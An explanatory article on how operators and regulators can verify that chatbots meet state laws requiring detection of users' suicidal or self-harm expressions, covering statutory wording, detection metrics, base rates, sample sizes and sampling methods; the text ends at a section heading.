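# Verifying that an AI model meets a legally required detection capability

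## What the laws require and how detection is measured

A growing number of US states let a company offer a conversational chatbot only if it has a procedure for recognising users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm and directing them to help. Verifying that a chatbot meets this duty requires evidence of how reliably it recognises such users. The statutes don't specify how often recognition must succeed or how to demonstrate that it does, so operators, auditors and regulators have to draw on methods from medicine, statistics and software testing.

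Most of these laws concern companion chatbots, systems that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship with a user over many sessions. Some laws define the term broadly enough to include general-purpose assistants. The duty falls on the operator, the company that makes the chatbot available to users, which may not be the company that built the underlying AI model. The operator's documented procedure is called its crisis protocol. It usually leads to a crisis referral, a message that directs the user to a suicide hotline, a text line or another crisis service. Some laws also require escalation, a stronger step such as connecting the user to a helpline or notifying a parent.

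*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, September 1, 2026) lists twelve states with laws of this type. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force by then, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. New York passed another chatbot law in October, but the state was already on the list, so the total in December 2026 is at least twelve. All twelve laws require a protocol for detecting suicidal or self-harm expressions and referring users to help, usually as a condition of offering the chatbot in the state.

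### The wording of five statutes

Under California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), section 22602(b) of the state's Business and Professions Code forbids an operator to let its chatbot talk with users "unless the operator maintains a protocol" to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a crisis referral "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". This provision mainly concerns what the chatbot produces. It requires detection by implication, because a system cannot respond to an expression it has not detected. The word "detect" appears only later, in the section on annual reports.

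Section 1701 of New York's General Business Law makes it unlawful to provide an AI companion without a protocol for making "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing" any suicidal thoughts or self-harm that a user expresses (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). The section is part of Article 47, which took effect on November 5, 2025. Violations can bring civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

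*Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) compares the operative wording of Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546 with that of California's law. Washington extends the duty to eating disorders. Oregon covers suicidal intent as well as ideation, and its protocol must use clinical best practices to determine further intervention for a user who keeps expressing such thoughts after a referral. Colorado's HB 26-1263 became law on May 29, 2026 (Colorado General Assembly, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*, 2026). It covers conversational AI services open to the general public, with a list of exemptions, and also provides for escalation when crisis indicators are repeated or severe.

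| Law | Duties begin | What the operator must have or do | Standard for the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | November 5, 2025 | Provide only a companion that "contains a protocol" | "Reasonable efforts" at detection |
| California, SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | "Maintains a protocol" | "Evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" |
| Washington, HB 2225 | January 1, 2027 | "Maintains and implements a protocol" | "Reasonable methods" for identifying expressions |
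| Oregon, SB 1546 | January 1, 2027 | "Has a protocol" | "Evidence-based methods for detecting" user input |
| Colorado, HB 26-1263 | January 1, 2027 | "Implement a protocol" | Evidence-based methods, for the annual report |

### Existence, adherence and performance

A law of this kind can require that a protocol exist, that the operator follow it, or that it work at a stated rate. An operator can easily meet the first two requirements without meeting the third. Suppose a company writes down ten phrases and programs its chatbot to send a hotline number whenever one of them appears. The protocol exists and the software applies it every time, but a user who describes the same intention in other words doesn't get the number.

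Different requirements need different evidence. A document is enough to prove that a protocol exists, and records of live conversations can show that referrals went out when the protocol called for them. Showing that the protocol catches, say, 95 of every 100 users who express suicidal thoughts requires testing it on cases whose right answers are already known. The law also has to set a detection rate to compare the result with.

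California's and Oregon's conditions require that a protocol exist, since the operator must "maintain" or "have" one. A court might well decide that a company does not maintain a protocol it ignores, and the law firm Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) summarises Oregon's duty as one to maintain and implement a protocol, which goes further than the wording Gluck reproduces. Washington and Colorado explicitly require adherence by using the verb "implement". New York's law is harder to classify. It requires the companion itself to contain the protocol, so a policy document that the software never uses would seem not to qualify.

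The laws also differ in what triggers a referral, which affects how they treat a miss, meaning a true case that the system fails to detect. New York requires a referral "upon detection", so if the system detects nothing, the referral clause does not apply and the dispute is over whether the efforts at detection were reasonable. In California and Oregon, the trigger is a user who "expresses" suicidal thoughts, so a user who did so and received no referral can at least point to a step that the protocol should have included. California lets people injured by a violation sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, but its text does not settle whether missing one user violates the duty to maintain a protocol.

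None of the five laws sets a minimum detection rate, and Tobey and colleagues list none in their comparison of the crisis provisions of all twelve laws. "Reasonable" and "evidence-based" describe how an operator goes about detection, without setting a minimum result. A judge could treat a high miss rate as proof that the efforts were unreasonable, but would have to decide alone what rate is too high.

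Colorado comes closest to requiring a level of performance. Its act, as quoted on the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, calls for "any additional metrics necessary to determine the efficacy and reliability" of an operator's safeguards, and it lets the Attorney General choose the metrics. The first draft rules on this came out on August 11, 2026, in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). The draft would require operators to explain how they find and handle failures to detect and to report the efficacy metrics they use, but it sets no required level of performance for crisis detection. It is stricter about detectors that estimate whether a user is a minor, for which operators would need test results showing "accuracy rates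 that are in line with industry standard rates". An industry average is a loose benchmark, and it could be a poor one if the whole industry performs badly.

The Department issued an interim draft on October 6, and the rules were still not final at the public hearing on October 26. Crenshaw (2026) wrote *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for that hearing on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. The comments report that the Attorney General plans to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies come into compliance. A company whose only failing is a mediocre detection rate would therefore probably not face a case in the first months.

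### Which laws mention evidence-based methods

At least four states use the phrase "evidence-based methods," the one phrase in these statutes that sounds like a scientific standard, but summaries of the statutes are not always reliable about it. Tobey and colleagues name Hawaii's law as the only one besides Oregon's with even an indirect reference to clinical practice, because it requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation. California's section 22603(d) contains the same requirement, as Gluck's comparison notes. So does Colorado's bill in the version that the House amended in April 2026, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026). The Department's August draft shows that the enacted statute kept the phrase, since it defines the phrase by reference to the section as enacted (roughly,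 a method that researchers have validated and tested for reliability, sensitivity and specificity).

The three states' texts apply this requirement to different things. Oregon applies it to detecting what users type, while Colorado's House text applies it only to preparing the annual report. California's requirement appears in the section on annual reports, but its wording does not limit it to those reports, and lawyers could argue either way about whether it covers live detection. The texts also differ in what must be measured or detected. "Measuring suicidal ideation" suggests assessing a person's state of mind, as a clinician does with a questionnaire. Oregon's "detecting input from the user" concerns a piece of text, so a company could do one without doing the other.

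### New York's rule on outputs

New York's second law, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), bars operators from giving minors any feature that "at any point" in an interaction generates certain outputs, including those that promote or facilitate suicide or self-harm. It adds no duty to detect anything and leaves Article 47 in place. The Attorney General can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act, S9051B, on October 28, 2026, according to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, by the consultant Brinsa (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

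This law matters for verification because it regulates what the chatbot does in a conversation, regardless of what the operator has written down. Brinsa reports a concern from the Future of Privacy Forum, the think tank that published Gluck's comparison, that the words "at any point" leave it uncertain whether a single unexpected output could make an operator liable. On that reading, the permitted failure rate would be zero for harmful outputs, but not for missed users. Missing a user can still lead to a harmful output, since a chatbot that fails to recognise a minor in crisis is more likely to answer a question it should have declined, and the answer could count as facilitation. According to Brinsa, California's newer SB 1119 relies instead on reasonable measures, risk assessments and independent audits.

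### Counting hits and misses

If a legislature had wanted to set a rate, it would have needed to choose which rate. Suppose clinicians read 100 invented conversations and judge that the user expresses suicidal thoughts in 10. Their judgment of each conversation is its reference label, the answer used to mark the detector right or wrong. The chatbot's detector then checks the same 100 conversations.

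| | System raises an alarm | System stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User expresses suicidal thoughts | 8 detected | 2 misses | 10 |
| User does not | 9 false alarms | 81 correctly left alone | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of conversations that are true cases, here 10 of 100, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system detects, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The other 2 are misses, or false negatives. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the system does not flag, here 81 of 90, or 90%. The other 9 are false alarms, or false positives. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are true cases, here 8 of 17, or about 47%.

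Sensitivity and positive predictive value both start from the same 8 conversations and are easy to confuse. Sensitivity is the chance that the system will notice a person in crisis, while positive predictive value is the chance that an alarm is real, which matters to the employees who review alarms. Colorado's August draft calls for a figure close to positive predictive value, named "referral accuracy", which is the share of an operator's referrals that went to users whose messages did involve suicidal ideation or self-harm risk. An operator could score perfectly on it by sending referrals only in the most blatant cases and missing everyone else.

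Overall accuracy, the share of all conversations that the system classifies correctly, is a poor measure of detection. The system in the table has an accuracy of 89%. A detector that never raised an alarm would miss every true case, yet its accuracy would be 90%, because 90 of the 100 conversations are not true cases. This problem gets worse as true cases become rarer.

One of these figures alone is not enough to judge a detector. Many detectors give each message a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a cut-off, which the operator can move. If a lower cut-off catches 9 of the 10 true cases but sets off 18 false alarms, sensitivity rises to 90%, specificity falls to 80% and positive predictive value drops to a third. At the extreme, a chatbot that shows a hotline number in every conversation has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. A statute that set only a minimum sensitivity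 would allow this, so any workable legal standard would also need a numerical limit on false alarms.

The reporting provisions in California, Oregon, Washington and Colorado all require the total number of referrals, which corresponds to the 17 in the table. This total counts detections and false alarms together and leaves out misses.

All of these figures also depend on the unit counted. Suppose a user expresses suicidal thoughts in three messages over one evening, and the system reacts only to the third. It detected one of three messages, but one of one conversation and one of one user. The conversation and user counts would differ if the user returned the next day and the system missed a fourth message. None of the five statutes specifies a unit for judging detection. Colorado's House text refers to a "user prompt", which suggests single messages, but its escalation clause covers "repeated"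 crisis indicators, and recognising repetition requires looking at more than one message. A claim of 95% sensitivity is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether it counts messages, conversations or users.

### Detecting an expression and responding to it

The measures above score only recognition, but the Washington and New York laws both refer to "detecting and addressing" suicidal expressions, which also covers how the chatbot responds. After a correct detection, a chatbot might give a working hotline number and invite the user to call. It might instead give a number for another country, or send the referral and then continue a role-play that encourages self-harm. A table of hits and misses would count all three as successful detections.

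A chatbot may also reply warmly to a sad message and suggest talking to a friend without having identified any risk of suicide. The reply may be a good one, but a test that looks for a crisis referral would count it as a miss if the clinicians had labelled the message a true case. Evaluators therefore need to score detection and response separately. Detection can be scored as yes or no, while judging a response takes a rubric covering, for example, whether the referral was correct, whether the chatbot avoided harmful content, and whether it escalated when the user repeated the thought. Oregon's law shows why escalation needs its own test. It requires additional intervention only after a first referral has failed to end the matter, so a test made of single messages can't check whether a chatbot meets that requirement.

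The duty to detect also concerns what people express. If a suicidal user talks only about football, a model that fails to flag them has not missed a case under a law about "expressions", although a clinician who knew the person would count them as one.

### The model and the product

Testing a chatbot can mean testing the bare model, which is the language model that produces the replies, or the whole product that reaches the user. The product can also include a separate classifier (a smaller program that scores each message for risk), a list of keywords, a banner with a hotline number beside the conversation, and staff who review flagged conversations. Colorado's August draft lists automated classification, pattern or keyword matching, and human review as methods of identifying risk that an operator's report could describe. Washington's law allows "automated or human-mediated responses".

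The statutes put the duty on the operator, so the operator's product has to comply, rather than the underlying model. A company that licenses another firm's model and adds no safeguards of its own cannot rely on tests of that firm's finished app, which may have included a classifier that the licensed model lacks. Similarly, a product does not fail to comply just because its model, tested alone, missed a case that the product's classifier would have caught.

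The results for each part also cannot simply be added together. In the example with 10 true cases, the classifier might detect 8, and the model, in its own replies, might refer 6 of the 10 users to a hotline. The product as a whole reaches 8 users if the classifier also detected all 6 of those cases, but it reaches all 10 if the 6 include both cases the classifier missed. Because the separate scores are the same either way, only a test of the assembled product can show how many users it reaches. False alarms accumulate in the same way, since each part contributes its own.

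Human reviewers who look only at flagged conversations can discard the 9 false alarms among the 17, which raises positive predictive value. They never see the 83 unflagged conversations, which include the 2 misses. They therefore cannot improve sensitivity, and can lower it if they dismiss a true case. To find its misses, an operator has to have people read some of the unflagged conversations.

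## Base rates and the number of test cases needed

The number of conversations those people would have to read depends mostly on how rare true cases are. In the invented example above, one conversation in ten was a true case, which is implausibly high for a general-purpose chatbot. Suppose instead that 1 in 1,000 of a chatbot's 1,000,000 monthly conversations is a true case (a few companies have published their own base rates), and that its detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%.

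| | System raises an alarm | System stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Non-cases | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

The detector finds 950 of the 1,000 true cases. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000 conversations, raising 9,990 false alarms. Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms are real, so the positive predictive value is 8.7%.

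The same calculation works for any detector. The share of all conversations that are detected true cases is the sensitivity times the base rate, here 0.95 × 0.001. The share that are false alarms is (1 − specificity) times the share of non-cases, here 0.01 × 0.999. Dividing the detections by all the alarms gives:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

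This is Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. The alarm raises the chance that a given conversation is a true case from 0.1% to 8.7%. The alarm is strong evidence, but true cases are so rare that most alarms are still false.

Specificity affects the positive predictive value here far more than sensitivity does. Detecting all 1,000 true cases would raise it only slightly, to 9.1%. Raising specificity to 99.9% instead would reduce false alarms to 999 and raise the positive predictive value to about 49%. How far an operator should raise the cut-off to increase specificity depends on how serious each kind of error is.

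The base rate matters just as much. With sensitivity fixed at 95% and specificity at 99%, the formula gives these values:

| Base rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% |

Test sets often contain about as many true cases as non-cases, so a company could truthfully report that 99% of its detector's alarms were correct in testing and then find that more than 90% of its alarms are false in use. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish-language safety classifier, describes this problem in real detectors. Detectors that raise many alarms score well on test sets made up largely of harmful texts. But only 11.4% of one detector's alarms were correct in an earlier study of real user traffic, where a few percent of the input was harmful. *Baszta* concludes that the ranking of detectors on one kind of data does not hold for the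 other.

One remedy is to recalculate the positive predictive value for realistic base rates. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-screening service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian), does this for base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. It uses the lowest sensitivity and the highest false-alarm rate that its data allow, because a small test can easily produce no false alarms, which would imply a positive predictive value of 100% at any base rate. If 100 non-cases set off no alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the positive predictive value would then also be about 3%.

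Sensitivity and specificity do not depend directly on the proportion of true cases. An evaluator can therefore measure them on a test set with plenty of true cases, as long as those cases resemble those found in actual use.

### Proving a low miss rate

Suppose a regulator requires proof that a system misses fewer than 1 in 100 true cases, and an evaluator tests the system on 100 true cases. A system that misses 1 in 100 on average fails this standard, but it has a 99% chance of catching each case, so its chance of catching all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A perfect score on this test is therefore not enough to show that a system meets the standard.

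In general, a system with a miss rate of p catches all of n independent cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to accept a claim when a system that failed to meet it would have had at most a 5% chance of doing so well. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest miss rate still compatible with a clean result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is nearly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators also call for it when a side effect has not appeared in any trial. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies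 it to safety tests of AI models. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes 299 cases without a failure, and showing one below 0.1% takes 2,995.

A system can miss a few cases and still meet the standard, but the evaluator then needs more cases:

| Miss rate to rule out | True cases needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
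| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

These numbers are for true cases only. Adding thousands of harmless conversations to a test helps measure specificity but not the miss rate. The numbers also apply to testing a single system, and showing that a new version is better than the old one usually takes many more true cases.

A rule that allowed no misses would often fail good systems. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, would have only about a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without a miss. To pass such systems more often, a regulator would need a larger test that allowed some misses.

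Before testing, the evaluator also has to fix the number of test cases and the number of misses allowed. A system with a miss rate of exactly 1% has roughly a 5% chance of completing 299 cases without a miss. An operator that kept trying new sets of 299 would have about an even chance of at least one run without a miss within 14 attempts, and could then publish only that run. Kaur recommends registering the test plan and pass criteria in advance, which would prevent this selective reporting if the operator also had to report every run.

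### Exact intervals when there are misses

When a system misses some cases, the evaluator can report a confidence interval, the range of sensitivities reasonably compatible with the result. The most widely used exact method is the Clopper–Pearson interval. For the detector in the earlier example, which caught 8 of 10 true cases, the lower end is the sensitivity at which 8 or more hits would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the sensitivity at which 8 or fewer would happen that rarely. The interval runs from 44% to 97%, so the test can hardly distinguish a poor detector from an excellent one. For 95 hits in 100 it runs from 89% to 98%, and for 950 in 1,000 from 93.5% to 96.3%.

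Many textbooks teach a simpler formula that assumes the errors follow a bell curve. It fails badly when the detection rate is near 100%. After 299 hits and no misses, it gives a margin of error of zero, as if the test had proved that the system never misses. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that this formula is erratic in more situations than statisticians had realised, and recommended other approximate methods. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends bell-curve error bars for tests of language models, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against them for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The 2025 paper's advice fits crisis tests better, because they often have few true cases and high scores.

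*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) explains that exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary because they guarantee at least the stated level of confidence in every situation. An operator may therefore need somewhat more cases to prove its claim. The extra testing seems reasonable when the claim is that a company has met a legal minimum.

An interval applies only to the kinds of cases the evaluator included. If all 299 test users say plainly that they want to die, a clean result shows that the system rarely misses plain statements, but it doesn't limit how often the system misses hints, slang or coded language. Kaur proves that, without some assumption linking test cases to real use, a clean test result puts no upper limit on failures in real use. Kaur also compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The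 prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Their designers meant them to imitate attacks on a model, so some difference from ordinary use is expected, but an evaluator cannot assume that invented messages resemble real ones.

### Why random samples of live traffic are inefficient

Real conversations avoid the problem of unrealistic test cases, but true cases are hard to find in them. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, clinicians would have to read about 299,000 randomly chosen conversations to find 299 true cases. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give a formula for the number of conversations that people must label to estimate sensitivity (computer scientists call it recall) with a standard error of w:

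labels needed = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (w² × base rate)

Estimating a sensitivity of 95% with a standard error of one percentage point takes 475,000 conversations if the base rate is 1 in 1,000. The number needed is inversely proportional to the base rate, so if true cases were ten times rarer, the test would need ten times as many conversations.

An audit by Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, shows how little a random sample can prove when the cases of interest are rare. They studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. Clinicians read 600 conversations drawn at random from 20,000 and found 6 that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash had offered crisis resources in all 6, and a language model that checked the conversations for such content had flagged all 6. That model's measured sensitivity of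 100% has an exact 95% confidence interval from 54.1% to 100%.

The paper also applies the rule of three to the 600 conversations and reports that at most 0.50% of them involved a failure to provide resources. This bound looks much stronger than the interval because its denominator is all conversations, only about 1% of which were true cases. A 0.5% failure rate across all conversations would therefore mean that about half of the users in crisis received no resources. The paper acknowledges that the bound is not an estimate of recall, but a regulator who saw only the 0.50% could easily mistake it for the miss rate among people in crisis.

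### Verification bias

Most operators that review conversations will start with the flagged ones. In the worked example, reviewers who read all 10,940 flagged conversations would confirm 950 true cases and find no misses, so the sensitivity calculated from these conversations would be 100% however many cases the detector missed. If complaints then revealed 10 misses, the operator would calculate a sensitivity of 950 out of 960, or 99%, when the true figure was 95%.

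Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when doctors confirm the diagnosis mainly in patients whose screening test was positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example in which 500 people are screened for cancer. The scan is abnormal in 100 people, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 people with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. If only people who have biopsies are counted, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

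To correct this, researchers scale each group up to its full size. If 50 of the 75 biopsied people with abnormal scans had cancer, then about 67 of all 100 people with abnormal scans did. If 5 of the 40 biopsied people with normal scans had cancer, then about 50 of all 400 people with normal scans did. The scan therefore found about 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of only 57%.

The correction is unstable when there are few misses. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%. With one cancer it would have been 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers also re-examine a published study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test, and calculate that a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

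Researchers often fail to notice the bias. A review of 112 studies in major medical journals found it in 54% of them, according to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*. Chatbot operators are at least as exposed to it, because reporting laws require them to give the number of referrals, which they can count without reviewing any unflagged conversations.

### Sampling the unflagged conversations

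The 50 misses in the worked example are among 989,060 unflagged conversations, or about 1 in 20,000. Suppose reviewers confirm the 950 detections and then read 10,000 unflagged conversations chosen at random. They will find half a miss on average, and about 60% of the time they will find none.

By the rule of three, if a sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations contains no misses, the miss rate among unflagged conversations could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. That would be about 297 misses in 989,060 conversations. The audit therefore shows only that sensitivity is at least 950 / (950 + 297), or about 76%, even though clinicians have read more than 20,000 conversations. To show that it is at least 90%, they would need to read about 28,000 unflagged conversations without finding a miss. At the true miss rate of 1 in 20,000, a sample that large has only about a one in four chance of containing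 no misses.

Lawyers have long faced a similar problem in e-discovery, the search of electronic records for documents relevant to a lawsuit, where one side often has to show that its search was thorough. In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, Webber (2012) points out that a small sample of the documents left behind may contain no relevant ones, falsely suggesting perfect recall (the share of relevant documents found). People who evaluate their own searches therefore have an incentive to take smaller samples. In one of his examples the true recall is 25%, but samples of 100 retrieved documents and 100 left behind produce an average estimate of 31%. A law that required only a best estimate of sensitivity from operators would create the same incentive, while requiring a lower confidence limit would reward larger samples.

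Webber also considers how to divide the reading between documents that the search returned and those it did not. In his scenarios, giving 20% of the reading to the returned documents and 80% to the rest produced intervals close to the narrowest possible, but made the estimate of positive predictive value less precise.

A general "margin of error" cannot replace these calculations. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that a claim of "±2% at a 95% confidence level" often means only that someone drew a random sample of about 2,400 documents. In the worked example, 2% of the unflagged conversations is nearly 20,000, or about twenty times the number of true cases. An audit with that margin could not show whether the detector had found almost all of the true cases or almost none.

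### Using scores to choose what people read

Reviewers can find more misses by reading the most suspicious unflagged conversations first. In stratified sampling, a computer program scores each conversation and sorts it into a group, or stratum, by score. Reviewers read a random sample from each group, with more from the groups where misses are likely, and then scale each result up to the size of its group. A bad program wastes effort but does not bias the estimate, because the program only affects which conversations people read, and people assign every label.

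Wei, Zufall and Jia studied stratified sampling for a law with a similar gap, the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of automated content moderation without defining accuracy. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), they ran a simple ten-keyword filter on about 1.7 million comments, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter's overall accuracy was nearly 95%, but it caught only 33% of the toxic comments. The best version of stratified sampling needed about half as many human labels as random sampling to estimate the toxicity that remained after filtering. In a simulation in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), stratification reduced the standard deviation of a recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014 with the same number of labels.

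Savings on this scale may not carry over to crisis detection. About 4.1% of the comments that the keyword filter left behind were toxic, while 0.005% of the unflagged conversations in the worked example involved a crisis. Wei and colleagues found that adding strata stopped helping when the content was rarer, because each stratum had too few samples.

Suppose a very good scoring program puts 45 of the 50 misses among the 10,000 most suspicious unflagged conversations. Reviewers who read all 10,000 find the 45, whereas a random sample of the same size would contain half a miss on average. They then read another 10,000 chosen at random from the remaining 979,060 and find no misses. The operator's best estimate of sensitivity is now 950 out of 995, or 95.5%, close to the true 95%. But the remainder could still contain about 294 more misses, so the guaranteed sensitivity is only about 74%. Scoring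 has made the estimate much more accurate without raising the guaranteed sensitivity. To raise it, the operator needs separate evidence that conversations with low scores contain very few true cases.

Importance sampling is a more flexible version of the same idea. Each conversation has its own chance of selection, usually higher when its score is higher, and reviewers weight it to compensate, so a conversation with a 1 in 100 chance counts as 100. Marchant and Rubinstein's method adjusts these chances as the labels come in. On one dataset with 1,075 negatives for every positive, random and simple stratified sampling had a mean squared error at least ten times that of the score-weighted methods, though they were estimating the F1 score, which combines recall and precision. Because of the weights, one unexpected miss can change the result sharply. In the example above, a single miss in the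 low-scoring remainder would count as about 98 and lower the estimated sensitivity from 95.5% to 87%.

Stamatis and colleagues ran the judge model four times on each conversation. In one batch of 10,000, the judge flagged 318 conversations in only one or two of the four runs. None of these was a true case without crisis resources, which puts the failure rate in this borderline group below about 0.94%. This result does not cover conversations that the judge never flagged, for which the only direct check was the random sample of 600.

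### Test cases that are not independent

The figure of 299 assumes independent cases, and many test sets do not have them. An evaluator might write 30 scenarios and produce ten paraphrases of each. If the system recognises one version of a scenario, it will probably recognise the others, so the 300 messages contain less information than 300 unrelated ones would. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

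design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of cases in each group and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With ten paraphrases of each scenario and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 300 messages have an effective sample size of about 158. This falls to about 55 with a correlation of 0.5, and to 30, the number of scenarios, with a correlation of 1. A test with no misses then shows a miss rate below roughly 2%, 5.5% or 10% respectively, instead of 1%. Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the bound is only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

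Effects of this size occur in real tests. Miller recalculated the standard errors for three language-model tests with related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

Repeated runs of the same scenario are the most extreme kind of group. Language models choose their words partly at random, so results can vary between runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of when models refuse harmful requests, found that a single run of one model disagreed with the majority of 20 runs on about 7.5% of prompts. Repetition therefore gives a better measurement of how the system handles that scenario, but no information about other scenarios. A system that recognises one message in all 299 runs has only been shown to recognise that message. Miller advises averaging the repeated answers to each question and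 treating the averages as the data.

Readers cannot always tell from published results which unit the testers counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which gives 4 harmful results among 328 prompts. The testers collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the 4 refers to prompts, so readers cannot calculate the failure rate per response, which is closer to what users experience. The unit can also be unclear in long conversations. If a tester sends 100 messages and adapts each one to the last reply, Kaur counts that as one trial. In live records, twenty conversations with the same user are also related, so an auditor who wants to know how many people the system misses should sample users.

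### Several detectors at once

Correlation also affects claims about products with more than one safeguard. Suppose a product has five safeguards, such as a keyword list and several classifiers, and each catches 60% of true cases. If their errors are independent, all five miss the same case with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so together they catch about 99%. If they all miss the same cases, together they catch 60%, the same as one alone.

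Real products will usually fall between these extremes. Suppose 20% of users in crisis write so indirectly that no signal detects them, while each signal independently catches 75% of the rest. Each signal still catches 60% overall, but the five together catch just under 80%, and adding more signals of the same kind could not raise this above 80%. If each signal has a specificity of 99% and their errors on non-cases are independent, the five together would produce about 49,000 false alarms in the worked example instead of 9,990.

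Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave the same items to nine models acting as judges and found that the panel carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The items did not concern suicide, but the result is a good reason to distrust any figure that an operator gets by multiplying models' miss rates.

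The useful measurement is how often the second safeguard catches what the first one missed. Stamatis and colleagues report this for Ash, which has a safety classifier separate from its conversational model. Clinicians confirmed 80 conversations in which the classifier had missed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the conversational model had offered crisis resources in 77 of them (96%). The clinicians found those 80 only because a judge model had flagged them, so the count excludes any case that the classifier, the conversational model and the judge all missed.

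## Validation studies of what counts as a true case

Every calculation so far assumes the reference labels are right, but two clinicians can read the same conversation differently. They may also disagree about what counts as a true case.

A true case can be a user who expressed a suicidal thought, a user who was in danger at the time of writing, or a user who later attempted suicide. These groups only partly overlap. Someone who types "I wish I could sleep and never wake up" after a bad week has expressed a suicidal thought by most definitions, but may be in no immediate danger and may never attempt suicide. Someone else may give away a dog, thank the chatbot for everything and attempt suicide two days later without ever mentioning death. Tested on these two users, a detector that flags only the first would have 100% sensitivity for expressed suicidal thoughts and 0% for later attempts.

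The chatbot statutes mostly concern what users express. Hospital screening instruments measure a person's current thoughts and danger, and much of the research on them tests whether they predict later suicide attempts. An operator that cites a figure from this research therefore has to say whether the figure is about expressions, current thoughts and danger, or later attempts.

### How the screening instruments work

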